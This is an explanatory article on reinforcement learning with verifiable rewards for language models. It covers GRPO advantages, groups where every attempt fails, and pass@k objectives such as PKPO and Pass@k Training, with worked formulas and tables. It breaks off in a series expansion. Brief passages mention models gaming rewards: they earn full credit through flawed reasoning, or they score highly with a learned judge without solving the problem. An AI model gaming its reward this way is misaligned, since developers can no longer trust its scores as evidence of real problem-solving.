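# Pass@k objectives and the weighting of failed attempts in reinforcement learning on hard reasoning problems

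## Why does training stall on problems a model almost never solves?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several complete answers to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training updates the model to make the right answers more likely. Developers use this method mainly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The update depends on the difference between right and wrong answers to the same problem, so a problem that gets only wrong answers contributes nothing. These are often the problems developers most want the model to solve. Some remedies keep the right-or-wrong mark but change how much each answer counts in the update. The best-known one trains the model to get at least one of several answers right, whereas ordinary training scores each answer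 separately.

### From a right-or-wrong mark to an update

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of an open language model. The paper starts from the existing method of training on human feedback and replaces the reward model (a neural network that predicts how people would rate an answer) with a verification function. This function compares the final answer with a reference for mathematics problems and runs tests for code. An *attempt* is one complete answer sampled from the model, including its reasoning, and it earns a reward of 1 or 0. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that its R1-Zero model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, when trained with rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper format. But the check covers only the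 final answer, so an attempt that reaches it through flawed reasoning still earns the full reward. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such attempts on multiple-choice questions.

Call the chance that a single attempt at a given problem passes the check its *success probability*, p. If π(y) is the probability that the model produces attempt y, and r(y) is the reward for it, then p is the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all possible attempts. Nobody can compute that sum, but its gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that p rises fastest, has a convenient form. Since ∇π = π·∇log π,

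∇p = Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y).

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own attempts, so we can estimate it by sampling some attempts, multiplying the gradient of each one's log-probability by its reward, and taking the mean. This is the *policy gradient*, and REINFORCE is its simplest version. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) explains that with rewards of 1 and 0, REINFORCE ignores wrong attempts and gives very noisy updates. The usual solution is to subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem. This reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient, and it gives wrong attempts a negative weight. The number that multiplies an attempt's gradient is called its *advantage*. A positive advantage raises the attempt's probability, a negative one lowers it,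 and an advantage of zero has no effect.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the version most of this literature starts from. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper alternative to methods that train a second network to supply the baseline. For each problem the model produces a *group* of G attempts. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every token of the attempt. Suppose a fraction q of the group is correct. The mean is then q and the standard deviation is √(q(1−q)), which gives

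- for a correct attempt, an advantage of √((1−q)/q);
- for a wrong attempt, an advantage of −√(q/(1−q)).

When four of eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one gets −1. When only one of the eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. The advantages in a group always sum to zero.

Training stalls on hard problems because the model so seldom produces even one correct attempt. When one attempt in eight does succeed, the seven failures do not drown it out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the update from one problem equals √(q(1−q)) times the difference between the average gradients of the correct and wrong attempts, where q is the fraction of attempts that are correct. The multiplier is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for one success in eight, so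 a single success still produces about two thirds of the largest possible multiplier.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

*Pass@1* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, which is just p. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k.

On a benchmark, researchers average these values over the problems, and the two averages can differ widely. If one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, and another solves every problem half the time, both have a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 8, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores above 99%.

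To measure pass@k, one samples n attempts, with n at least k, and counts the c correct ones. The standard estimate, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all size-k subsets that contain only wrong attempts. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give a short proof that the estimate is unbiased: every subset of size k is itself a fair trial of k independent attempts, so averaging over all the subsets keeps the expected value right. They also prove that no unbiased estimate exists when n is smaller than k. The tempting shortcut, putting the observed success rate c/n into the formula for pass@k, comes out too low on average. With 16 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 4, the shortcut gives 41% and the unbiased estimate 45%.

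### When every attempt fails

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1−p)^G, which is 1 minus pass@G. This probability falls quickly as G grows for moderately hard problems, but very slowly for the hardest.

| Success probability p | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
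| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

In an *all-failed group*, every reward is 0, so the mean and every difference from it are also 0. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation, which is 0 too, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is therefore exactly 0, as it is in some variants of GRPO that skip the division. A group in which every attempt is correct also gives zero advantages, but there the model has little left to learn.

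When training R1-Zero, DeepSeek drew 16 attempts per question and went through the question set about 1.6 times. A problem that stayed at p = 0.01 would have produced a usable group on only 15% of visits, so most such problems would never have affected the model during the run.

All-failed groups are common in practice. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tracked their share while training Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 256 problems per step, with 8 attempts each. The share peaked near 95% early in training and was still around 20% late in the run, when up to 40% of groups were entirely correct. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 35% of problems had no correct attempt in its runs with 1.5B- and 7B-parameter models. It also reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of such problems and relative test score. This correlation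 does not establish that all-failed groups lower scores, because a model that is better for any reason will fail fewer problems.

The loss of signal is also self-reinforcing. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model on 256 hard problems, alone and mixed with 256 easier ones. With the mixture, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but levelled off below the model trained on hard problems alone. They attribute this to interference, in which updates favour problems that already yield reward, and improving on those can hold back the rest. When they trained on a single hard problem, reward often stayed at zero until one attempt happened to succeed, after which the model learned the problem quickly.

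### Discarding groups, or sampling more

The most common response is to discard such groups. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a version called dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing problems and drops every group that is all right or all wrong, updating the model only once the batch is full of mixed groups. Adding this step to a recipe that already included several other changes raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50. This gain is weak evidence about hard problems, since the step removes both kinds of uniform group and the paper motivates it mainly with the all-correct kind. The step keeps the batch from shrinking and becoming noisier as more groups drop out.

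Discarding a hard problem when every attempt fails still leaves the model with no correct attempt to learn from. The filter also tilts the training set away from hard problems. At 8 attempts per problem, a problem with p = 0.5 passes the filter 99% of the time, while one with p = 0.01 passes only 8% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) similarly objects that a uniform group size steers training towards problems of middling difficulty.

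Discarding groups also means sampling more problems. If a share s of groups is discarded, filling the batch takes 1/(1−s) times as many, or about 1.5 times at 35%, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the discarded attempts have already used computing time. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports 3 to 9 times more samples per batch. The DAPO team argues that a few very long attempts often dominate generation time, so the extra sampling need not slow training much, though this depends on how the training system schedules its work.

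*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that as p approaches 0, dynamic sampling multiplies the average advantage of wrong attempts without limit but barely changes that of correct ones. At p = 0.01 with 8 attempts, only about 7% of wrong attempts share a group with a success, so keeping only those groups makes the average penalty on a wrong attempt roughly 15 times larger. The average for correct attempts barely changes because they nearly always share a group with wrong ones already. The paper concludes that the model learns to avoid the failures it has seen without strengthening the successes. But the advantages within each surviving group are unchanged and still sum to zero, so the effect may come more from which groups fill the batch than from any new imbalance inside them.

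An alternative is to sample more attempts per problem. Li and colleagues calculate that a problem with p = 0.01 needs about 100 attempts on average before its group contains both correct and incorrect answers, and about 229 for a 90% chance of this. Giving every problem that many would take too much compute, and most of the attempts would go to problems that needed only a handful. Bay and Yearick estimate that the average update reaches 95% of its large-group value with a group of 11 attempts at p = 0.5 and 69 at p = 0.05. Li and colleagues therefore move attempts from easy problems to hard ones within a fixed budget, giving up to 93 to a single problem. This allows training on harder problems, but at any budget some problems are still too hard. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, calls these problems the "dead zone".

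### Successes that come often, rarely or never

Whether a remedy can work depends largely on how often the model already succeeds.

When successes are sampled often, most groups contain at least one correct attempt, so ordinary GRPO has something to compare. By a formula from Luo and colleagues, this stops being true once p, the chance that an attempt is correct, drops below about 8% with 8 attempts per group, 4% with 16, or 1% with 64.

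When a model can solve a problem but rarely does, most groups of attempts contain no correct answer. When a correct attempt does appear, the training method has to set how strongly the update reinforces it. Methods that give rare successes more weight suit this case.

Training can stall because the model produces no correct attempt in as many tries as developers can practically sample. Reweighting then has no successes to upweight, so any training signal has to come from the failed attempts themselves or from an outside source, such as part of a written solution.

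Whether a problem counts as never solved depends on how many attempts the model gets and how long they can be. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so p, its chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is hardly ever exactly zero, and a run of failures only puts an upper bound on it. A problem with p = 0.046 would still fail 64 times in a row about once in 20 trials. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, Bay and Yearick count 4.0% that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B never solved in 64 attempts, but it would probably solve some of those occasionally if given more attempts. Qu and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct found a correct answer to fewer than half the problems in the DAPO training set in 32 attempts of up to 16,000 tokens, but they warn that cutting attempts short can make an easy problem look hard. For their own hard set, they allowed 32,000 tokens and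 up to 128 attempts. Even on that set, ordinary training eventually earned some reward on about 6% of the problems when it ran long enough.

### Changing the weights or adding a reward

An all-failed group can also provide a signal if training includes an *auxiliary reward* for something besides correctness, such as brevity, tidy format or plausible intermediate steps. Unlike changes to the objective or the advantages, which adjust how much each success and failure counts, an auxiliary reward gives the model a second goal. This is risky in GRPO because dividing by the group's standard deviation can give a tiny bonus as much weight as correctness. Suppose all eight attempts are wrong and four of them earn a bonus of 0.01 for being short. The standard deviation is then 0.005, and the advantages are +1 and −1, exactly as large as in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers. *Self-Improvement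 with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this cancellation of the bonus's size for groups that agree on one answer, right or wrong. *EFRame* (2025) describes wrong answers earning credit for being shorter, and keeps to the 1-or-0 reward where possible.

In mixed groups, a correct attempt can get a negative advantage if the reward also depends on something else, such as format. If correctness and format earn 1 point each and three attempts score 2, a fourth that is correct but badly formatted scores 1, which is below the mean of 1.75. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that this can happen with combined rewards in general. When a learned judge scores answers or reasoning steps, the model can also find ways to earn high scores without solving the problem. DeepSeek left such judges out of R1-Zero's training for that reason.

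None of this rules out auxiliary rewards. DeepSeek later added one for keeping to a single language, accepting slightly lower performance for more readable reasoning. Some designs also limit the harm. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), for example, applies its length penalty only to correct attempts, so the advantages in an all-failed group stay at zero. Still, someone who only wants the model to solve harder problems has good reason to leave the reward alone and change how attempts are weighted. Weighting them for pass@k also changes the objective, because the model is no longer trained to make a single attempt as good as possible.

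## How does one train a model on pass@k?

Training on pass@k scores k attempts at a problem as a set. The set scores 1 if any attempt is correct and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average score. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) treats this as one case of maximising the expected value of a function that scores k independent answers together. When each answer is marked right or wrong, the expected pass@k score is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that a single attempt is correct. Most effects of pass@k training follow from this formula.

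### One multiplier per problem

Since pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k, the chain rule gives

∇pass@k = k(1−p)^(k−1) · ∇p.

For any one problem, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of pass@1, ∇p, multiplied by k(1−p)^(k−1). Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that (1−p)^(k−1) is the chance that k−1 other attempts all fail. A correct attempt changes the score of its set only when all the others fail, so it adds less on average as the others become more likely to succeed.

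The multiplier is positive, so the pass@k gradient for a problem points in the same direction as the pass@1 gradient. On average, a model trained on one problem alone would follow the same path under either objective, but at a different speed. The paths differ when a model trains on many problems at once, because all the updates act on the same parameters and the multiplier sets how much each problem counts in the sum. *Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) likewise describes pass@k training as reweighting questions by difficulty without changing the relative weight of the tokens inside an answer.

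| Success probability p | Multiplier at k = 4 | Multiplier at k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 | under 0.001 |

At k = 4, the multiplier for a problem with p = 0.01 is about 8 times the multiplier for a problem with p = 0.5. At k = 8, it is about 119 times as large. The leading factor of k is the same for every problem, so it works like a higher learning rate. Without that factor, the multiplier never exceeds 1, so pass@k training favours hard problems by giving easy ones less weight.

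The hardest problems do not come to dominate either. The pass@1 gradient is p(1−p) times the difference between the average gradients of correct and wrong attempts, and p(1−p) is tiny when p is tiny. (GRPO's update has the square root of this factor.) Pass@k training multiplies p(1−p) by k(1−p)^(k−1), which gives k·p(1−p)^k and a peak at p = 1/(k+1). At k = 4, the factor is therefore largest for problems the model solves one time in five, compared with one time in two for pass@1. A problem with p = 0.01 moves from 4% of the peak value under pass@1 to 12% under pass@4, but it still counts for much less than a problem of moderate difficulty.

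### The lone success

The value of p in the formula is unknown. Substituting the observed success rate for it gives a biased estimate, as it did for pass@k itself, so training methods estimate the whole gradient from sampled attempts.

The simplest estimate of the pass@k gradient takes k attempts, adds up the gradients of their log-probabilities and multiplies the sum by the score of the set. It is correct on average but very noisy, because every attempt in a successful set gets the same credit whether or not it helped. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* that its variance grows in proportion to k, whereas more attempts reduce the variance in ordinary pass@1 training.

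Their remedy compares the score of the set with the score it would have had without the attempt in question:

A_i = max(r_1, …, r_k) − max(all the rewards except r_i).

The subtracted term does not depend on attempt i, so the estimate stays unbiased. With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantage is 1 for a correct attempt when the other k−1 attempts all fail, and 0 in every other case. The other attempts all fail with probability (1−p)^(k−1), so summing over the k attempts gives an expected gradient of k(1−p)^(k−1)·∇p, which matches the formula above.

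The drawback of this method is that its signal is sparse. If a set contains two or more successes, none of them earns credit, because the set would have passed without it. With k = 8, the chance that a set contains exactly one success is at most 39%, when the success rate p is 1/8, and falls to 3% at p = 0.5. Tang and colleagues note that, in general, the signal is densest when the success rate is around 1/k. They suspect this is why their 70B-parameter model gained little from the method on the training problems of MATH, a set of competition questions, where its pass@4 was already about 90%.

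They also tried subtracting the set's average advantage from each attempt's advantage, so that the advantages sum to zero. With k = 8, a lone success then gets 7/8 and each failure gets −1/8. They call this variant biased because its expected gradient is no longer the gradient of pass@k. It is the gradient of the set's average score after one attempt is removed, which for independent attempts is pass@(k−1). The variant therefore trains on pass@7 when k = 8, and on ordinary pass@1 when k = 2.

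In either form, the method ties the objective to the number of attempts sampled per problem. A developer who samples 16 attempts has to train on pass@16 or split them into smaller sets.

### Averaging over subsets

Walder and Karkhanis remove that restriction with Pass-at-k Policy Optimization (PKPO), which works for any k up to the number of attempts n. PKPO computes the plain gradient estimate for each subset of k attempts and averages these estimates over all C(n, k) subsets, just as the unbiased estimate of pass@k averages scores.

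Suppose c of the n attempts are correct. An attempt's reward is the number of size-k subsets that include it and contain at least one success, divided by C(n, k). We can count these subsets without listing them.

- A correct attempt belongs to C(n−1, k−1) subsets, and all of them succeed because the attempt itself is correct. Its reward is C(n−1, k−1)/C(n, k), which simplifies to k/n.
- A wrong attempt belongs to just as many subsets, but each one succeeds only if one of the k−1 companions is correct. Its reward is (k/n)·ρ(n−1, c, k−1).

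Here ρ(n, c, k) is the usual pass@k estimate, 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k). In the second formula, it is the share of possible companion sets that contain a success. The values of the two formulas replace the original rewards of 1 and 0, and the rest of the training code can stay the same.

Averaging over all subsets of k attempts lowers the variance because the update no longer depends on how the attempts happen to be grouped. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and k = 4. One could split the attempts at random into two sets of four and apply the method of Tang and colleagues to each. In three splits out of seven, both successes land in the same set, so neither is a lone success and the problem produces no update. In the other four, each success gets full credit. Averaging over all 70 subsets gives each success four sevenths of full credit every time, which equals its expected credit under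 random splitting.

When k = n, each group has only one subset of size k, so there is nothing to average. If p = 0.2 and n = 16, only the 11% of groups with exactly one success produce a signal at k = 16, compared with about 97% of groups at k = 4. The two settings have different objectives, so their noise is not directly comparable, but the example shows how much sampling is wasted when k = n.

Walder and Karkhanis compared the variance of these methods on a one-parameter toy problem, using 10,000 gradient estimates per method at k = 4. Averaging over all subsets with a baseline like that of Tang and colleagues had the lowest variance. Applying the same baseline to separate sets of four gave higher variance. They attribute the rise in variance as k approaches n to the shrinking number of subsets, but this cannot be the whole reason, since 16 attempts contain 12,870 subsets of eight and only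 1,820 subsets of four. Larger subsets also overlap more, so averaging over them cancels less of the noise.

Choosing k separately from n also lets developers change k during a run. In one experiment, Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1.

### Choosing a baseline

Without a baseline, PKPO's transformed rewards are never negative, so they raise the probability of every attempt in a group that contains a success, though by different amounts. The expected gradient is still correct, but the increase shared by all attempts adds noise. GRPO reduces such noise by subtracting the group's average reward, which would bias the gradient here. Each transformed reward depends on all the attempts, so even the average of the other attempts' rewards depends on the attempt being evaluated.

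Walder and Karkhanis offer two ways to avoid this. One recalculates the other attempts' transformed rewards without attempt i, then subtracts their average from attempt i's transformed reward. This requires k < n. With one success in eight attempts and k = 4, the success keeps its reward of 0.5 and each failure's reward drops from 0.214 to −0.11.

The other applies the idea of Tang and colleagues inside every subset, by subtracting the score the subset would have without attempt i. With right-or-wrong rewards this leaves

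- C(n−c, k−1)/C(n, k) for a correct attempt;
- 0 for a wrong attempt.

When k = n, it is exactly the lone-success rule. Walder and Karkhanis used this version in their language-model experiments because it had low variance on the toy problem, though they recommend trying both. Wrong attempts have no direct effect on the update in this version and become less likely only because correct ones gain probability, whereas GRPO directly lowers the probability of wrong attempts.

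Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, object that this still leaves the average advantage above zero. For each attempt i, they subtract another baseline, the average score of the other attempts calculated without i. They score each other attempt j by comparing it only with attempts other than i and j, hence the name "leave-two-out". They leave i out of these comparisons because its success would lower the scores of other successful attempts. The resulting advantages sum to zero in every group, and the expected gradient stays the same. The method needs at least k + 1 attempts per group.

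In a simulated choice among many options, Takashiro and colleagues confirmed that the simpler leave-one-out average is biased. Its error stopped shrinking as they averaged more groups, while the error of leave-two-out kept falling. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with k = 2 and estimated that gradient variance was 77% lower than PKPO's by the end of training. They inferred the variance from running averages that the optimiser already keeps, because measuring it directly takes a lot of computation for a language model. A reduction this large means the choice of baseline matters in practice, even between methods with the same expected gradient.

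### Graded rewards

PKPO also handles rewards between 0 and 1, such as the share of unit tests a program passes. The objective is then the expected highest reward among k attempts, called max@k. When each reward is either 0 or 1, max@k is the same as pass@k.

The max@k estimate is a weighted sum of the n rewards, sorted from lowest to highest. The reward in position i is the best in a subset of k when the other k−1 members come from the i−1 positions below it, so its weight is C(i−1, k−1)/C(n, k). With eight attempts and k = 4, the best reward has a weight of 0.5, the next four have 0.286, 0.143, 0.057 and 0.014, and the lowest three have none. Raising k shifts weight toward the best rewards, from equal weights at k = 1 to all the weight on the single best at k = 8.

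For the gradient, each attempt's transformed reward is the sum of the best rewards in all k-attempt subsets that contain it, divided by C(n, k). The same baselines apply. Walder and Karkhanis show that this takes little more computation than sorting the rewards, and they used it for programming problems with several tests each. Graded rewards can also produce an update from a group in which no program passes every test, provided some score higher than others. With right-or-wrong rewards, such a group produces no update, because no subset contains a success and every transformed reward is 0.

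### Pass@k Training in three versions

Walder and Karkhanis start from the gradient. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) starts from GRPO and changes what it scores. The paper compares three successive versions of its method, Pass@k Training, on text mazes with the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

*Full sampling* splits the attempts at a problem into non-overlapping subsets of size k. A subset's reward is 1 if it contains a success and 0 otherwise. The method then computes GRPO's advantages from the subsets' rewards and gives each attempt the advantage of its subset. This is simple but requires many attempts. With k = 4, getting 32 subsets takes 128 attempts.

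*Bootstrap sampling* reuses attempts by drawing random subsets of size k from the n attempts until it has n subsets. Each attempt's advantage is the sum of the advantages of the subsets it appears in. With 32 attempts, this did about as well on pass@k as full sampling with 128. But the random draw adds noise. An attempt appears in k subsets on average, but some appear in more and some in fewer, so two identical failures can get quite different advantages. Pass@k dropped sharply around step 400 of one run, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of instability.

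*Analytical derivation* replaces the random draw with its exact average over all possible subsets. The mean reward of a subset is R = ρ(n, c, k), the same pass@k estimate that PKPO uses, and the standard deviation is σ = √(R(1−R)). The advantages are then

- for a correct attempt, (1−R)/σ;
- for a wrong attempt, (1 − R − f)/σ, where f = C(n−c−1, k−1)/C(n−1, k−1).

Every subset that contains a correct attempt succeeds, so a correct attempt's advantage is that of a successful subset, (1−R)/σ. For a wrong attempt, f is the share of its subsets in which all the other attempts are also wrong. Averaging (1−R)/σ over its successful subsets and −R/σ over its failed ones gives the second formula. Chen and colleagues found this version steadier than bootstrap sampling, and it can be calculated from n, c and k without forming any subsets.

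Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the advantage of a wrong attempt always equals −c/(n−c) times that of a correct one, the same ratio as in GRPO. Pass@k Training therefore multiplies both of GRPO's advantages by the same number, √((1−R)/R)·√(q/(1−q)), where q = c/n is the observed success rate. Within a group, this changes only the size of the update, as the gradient formula requires.

They contrast this with their estimator, which multiplies each ordinary advantage by an estimate of the chance that k−1 of the other attempts fail. The multiplier differs between correct and wrong attempts at a problem because the other attempts include one fewer success when the attempt itself is correct. The estimator also reduces the weight of easy problems more steeply than Pass@k Training does. Takashiro and colleagues add that their leave-two-out advantages are a fixed multiple of the advantages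 that Chen and colleagues compute before dividing by σ, although the two papers derive them differently.

### Eight attempts, k = 4

The table gives the values for eight attempts at one problem, with the value for a correct attempt first and the value for a wrong attempt second.

| Correct out of 8 | PKPO, no baseline | PKPO, as in its experiments | Pass@k Training | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.214 | 0.5, 0 | 1, −0.143 | 2.65, −0.38 |
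| 2 | 0.5, 0.357 | 0.286, 0 | 0.52, −0.17 | 1.73, −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.443 | 0.143, 0 | 0.28, −0.17 | 1.29, −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.486 | 0.057, 0 | 0.12, −0.12 | 1, −1 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.014, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.77, −1.29 |
| 6 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.58, −1.73 |

PKPO sums its terms over the group while GRPO averages them, so the numbers can be compared within a column but not across a row.

In the row with one success, 35 of the 70 subsets of four contain the correct attempt, so its PKPO reward is 35/70 = 0.5. Each wrong attempt also belongs to 35 subsets, of which 20 contain only wrong attempts and 15 contain the correct one, so its reward is 15/70 = 0.214. Half of all subsets succeed, so R and σ in Pass@k Training are both 0.5. The correct attempt gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1, and each wrong one gets (1 − 0.5 − 20/35)/0.5 = −0.143.

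With four successes, only one of the 70 subsets fails, the one made up of the four wrong attempts. The group has nearly solved the problem by the pass@4 standard, so Pass@k Training shrinks the advantages to about 0.12 for correct attempts and −0.12 for wrong ones. With five or more successes, every subset of four contains a correct attempt, so the rewards are all equal and the advantages are zero. GRPO can still assign large advantages in such a group. With six successes, it gives each of the two failures an advantage of −1.73.

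Every advantage in the table is smaller in magnitude under Pass@k Training than under GRPO, even in the hardest group, where a lone success gets 1 instead of 2.65. But Pass@k Training gives hard problems more weight relative to easier ones. Under GRPO, the absolute advantages sum to 5.3 in the group with one success and 8 in the group with four, so the harder problem has about two thirds of the weight of the easier one. Under Pass@k Training, the sums are 2 and 0.96, so the harder problem has about twice the weight.

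Chen and colleagues use the same sum to explain why their method works. With 32 attempts per problem and k = 8, they report that the sum peaks at a success rate of 25% under their method, compared with 50% under GRPO. However, their formulas give a peak at 25% for k = 4. For k = 8, the peak is at 4 correct attempts out of 32, or 12.5%, so the shift towards hard problems is even stronger than they describe.

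They also tested how the treatment of easy problems affects training. Removing easy problems from GRPO's updates improved results at first, but training then levelled off much as before. When they instead reduced the advantage gradually towards zero as the success rate rose, the training reward kept climbing. They conclude that the model gets stuck when it learns too much from easy problems, but they call the finding preliminary.

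Smaller advantages also lead to smaller updates. Chen and colleagues found that training slowed as they raised k from 4 to 16, and that a higher learning rate made up for it. At four times the original rate, training with k = 8 overtook training with k = 4 at the original rate. A higher learning rate enlarges all updates equally, so it can also give hard problems more absolute weight, but raising the learning rate would do the same for GRPO.

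No setting of k or the learning rate rescues an all-failed group, because both methods, like GRPO, assign zero to every attempt in it.

### Why a wrong attempt can share credit

PKPO gives a wrong attempt a reward of 0.214, and full sampling can give it a positive advantage, because pass@k assigns its reward to the whole set of attempts. If one attempt out of four is correct, the set succeeds, and its score alone does not show which attempt was correct. Walder and Karkhanis present the reward for wrong attempts as a way to encourage exploration. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that a failed attempt may contain a useful idea, which a model would abandon if it were punished for every failure.

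Full sampling can give a wrong attempt a positive advantage in a single random split, but never on average. In the earlier example of eight attempts with one success, full sampling with k = 4 gives +1 to all four attempts in the subset that contains the success, including three wrong ones, and −1 to the four in the other subset. Over many random splits, a given wrong attempt lands in the same subset as the success three times in seven, so its average advantage is 3/7 − 4/7 ≈ −0.143, which matches the analytical value. GRPO gives the same attempt −0.38, so pass@k training penalizes wrong attempts less, but it also shrinks the advantage of the correct attempt by the same factor.

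Chen and colleagues tested whether pass@k training could help because it rewards some wrong attempts. They ran ordinary training on these mazes but changed the reward from 0 to 1 for a random 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong attempts. Both pass@1 and pass@k got worse, and they declined further as that share rose and as training continued.

The test is less decisive about shared credit. In pass@k training, a wrong attempt can receive a reward only when the group also contains a success, and that success always receives at least as much. Random flips satisfy neither condition. With 32 attempts, a 10% flip rate marks about three attempts in an all-failed group as successes, and the model then learns to repeat mistakes. PKPO's experiments are better evidence on whether shared credit is necessary. Their baseline cancels shared credit completely for right-or-wrong rewards, so wrong attempts receive exactly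 zero, and training still raised pass@k.

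## Which other objectives give rare successes more weight?

Pass@k training multiplies each problem's gradient ∇p by k(1−p)^(k−1), but other multipliers also favour hard problems. Any increasing function F(p) can serve as the objective. By the chain rule, its gradient is F′(p)·∇p, so the slope F′(p) is the problem's weight. If F is steep near p = 0 and flattens as p grows, rare successes count for more.

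### From a function of p to an advantage

Thrampoulidis and colleagues turn any smooth F into a training method in three steps:

1. Differentiate F to get the weight F′(p).
2. Replace p in that weight with q, the fraction of the group that is correct.
3. Replace ∇p with its usual estimate, which subtracts the group's average from each reward.

The advantage is then F′(q)·(1−q) for a correct attempt and −F′(q)·q for a wrong one. In existing GRPO code this is a one-line change.

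The recipe also works in reverse, deriving the function a method maximises from its advantages. GRPO divides by the standard deviation √(q(1−q)), so its F′(p) is 1/√(p(1−p)), and integrating gives F(p) = 2·arcsin(√p). This function is highest at p = 1, so GRPO and ordinary pass@1 training have the same ideal outcome, but they weight problems differently during training. GRPO's weight is about 10 at p = 0.01, 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.99, so it gives nearly solved problems as much weight as those the model almost never solves. Davis and Recht (2025) independently derived the same kind of result. For the Pass@k Training of Chen and colleagues, the function is (2/k)·arcsin(√pass@k).

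The match between advantages and F is exact only for very large groups. In small groups, q is a rough estimate of p, and two methods with the same F can behave differently. Thrampoulidis and colleagues saw this when they compared an unbiased and a biased estimate of the same pass@k weighting, using a 0.5B-parameter model trained on sums of two products with 8 attempts per problem. The unbiased estimate gave better pass@k at most values of k when training targeted k = 2, but the biased one did better at the larger values of k when training targeted k = 3.

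### Multiplying by the failure rate

A simple way to stop GRPO from boosting nearly solved problems is to multiply its advantages by the failure rate, 1−q. The weight becomes √((1−p)/p), which falls steadily as p rises, and the function becomes

F(p) = arcsin(√p) + √(p(1−p)).

The first term is half of GRPO's function. The second is the standard deviation of the reward, which is largest at p = 0.5, so adding it makes the function steeper below that point and flatter above it. The sum still peaks at p = 1. Thrampoulidis and colleagues interpret the second term as a regulariser, a term that keeps a model from fitting its training problems too closely.

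Moonshot AI achieved much the same effect when training its Kimi 1.5 model by sampling problems in proportion to their failure rate. *F-GRPO* (2026) uses the failure rate raised to an adjustable power as the multiplier. Chen and colleagues mix pass@k advantages with ordinary ones, with the pass@k share equal to q. With 16 attempts and k of 6 or more, the mixture is almost the same as multiplying by the failure rate.

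Whether the second term is a regulariser depends on the starting objective. The pass@2 multiplier is 2(1−p), so in large groups the same rule is GRPO reweighted for pass@2, as Thrampoulidis and colleagues acknowledge. They also try adding the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome, multiplied by an adjustable coefficient. When the coefficient is above about 1.5, the objective peaks below p = 1, so it penalises a model for solving a training problem every time.

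Their tests on real mathematics problems are small. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 40 steps and averaged the results over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, another school competition. Multiplying by the failure rate lowered pass@1 from 21.3% to 20.5% and raised pass@256 from 72.5% to 74.4%. But on AIME 2025 alone, pass@256 fell from 56.7% to 53.3%. An AIME year has 30 problems, so this is a difference of one problem. On AIME 2024, pass@256 rose by two problems.

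### Maximising log p

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) introduces MaxRL, which uses the objective F(p) = log p, where p is the combined probability of all attempts that lead to the right answer. Ordinary supervised training also maximises the log-probability of the right answer. The weight is 1/p, so doubling p from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the objective as much as doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8.

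This objective combines pass@k for every k. The logarithm has the series

log p = −[(1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + …],

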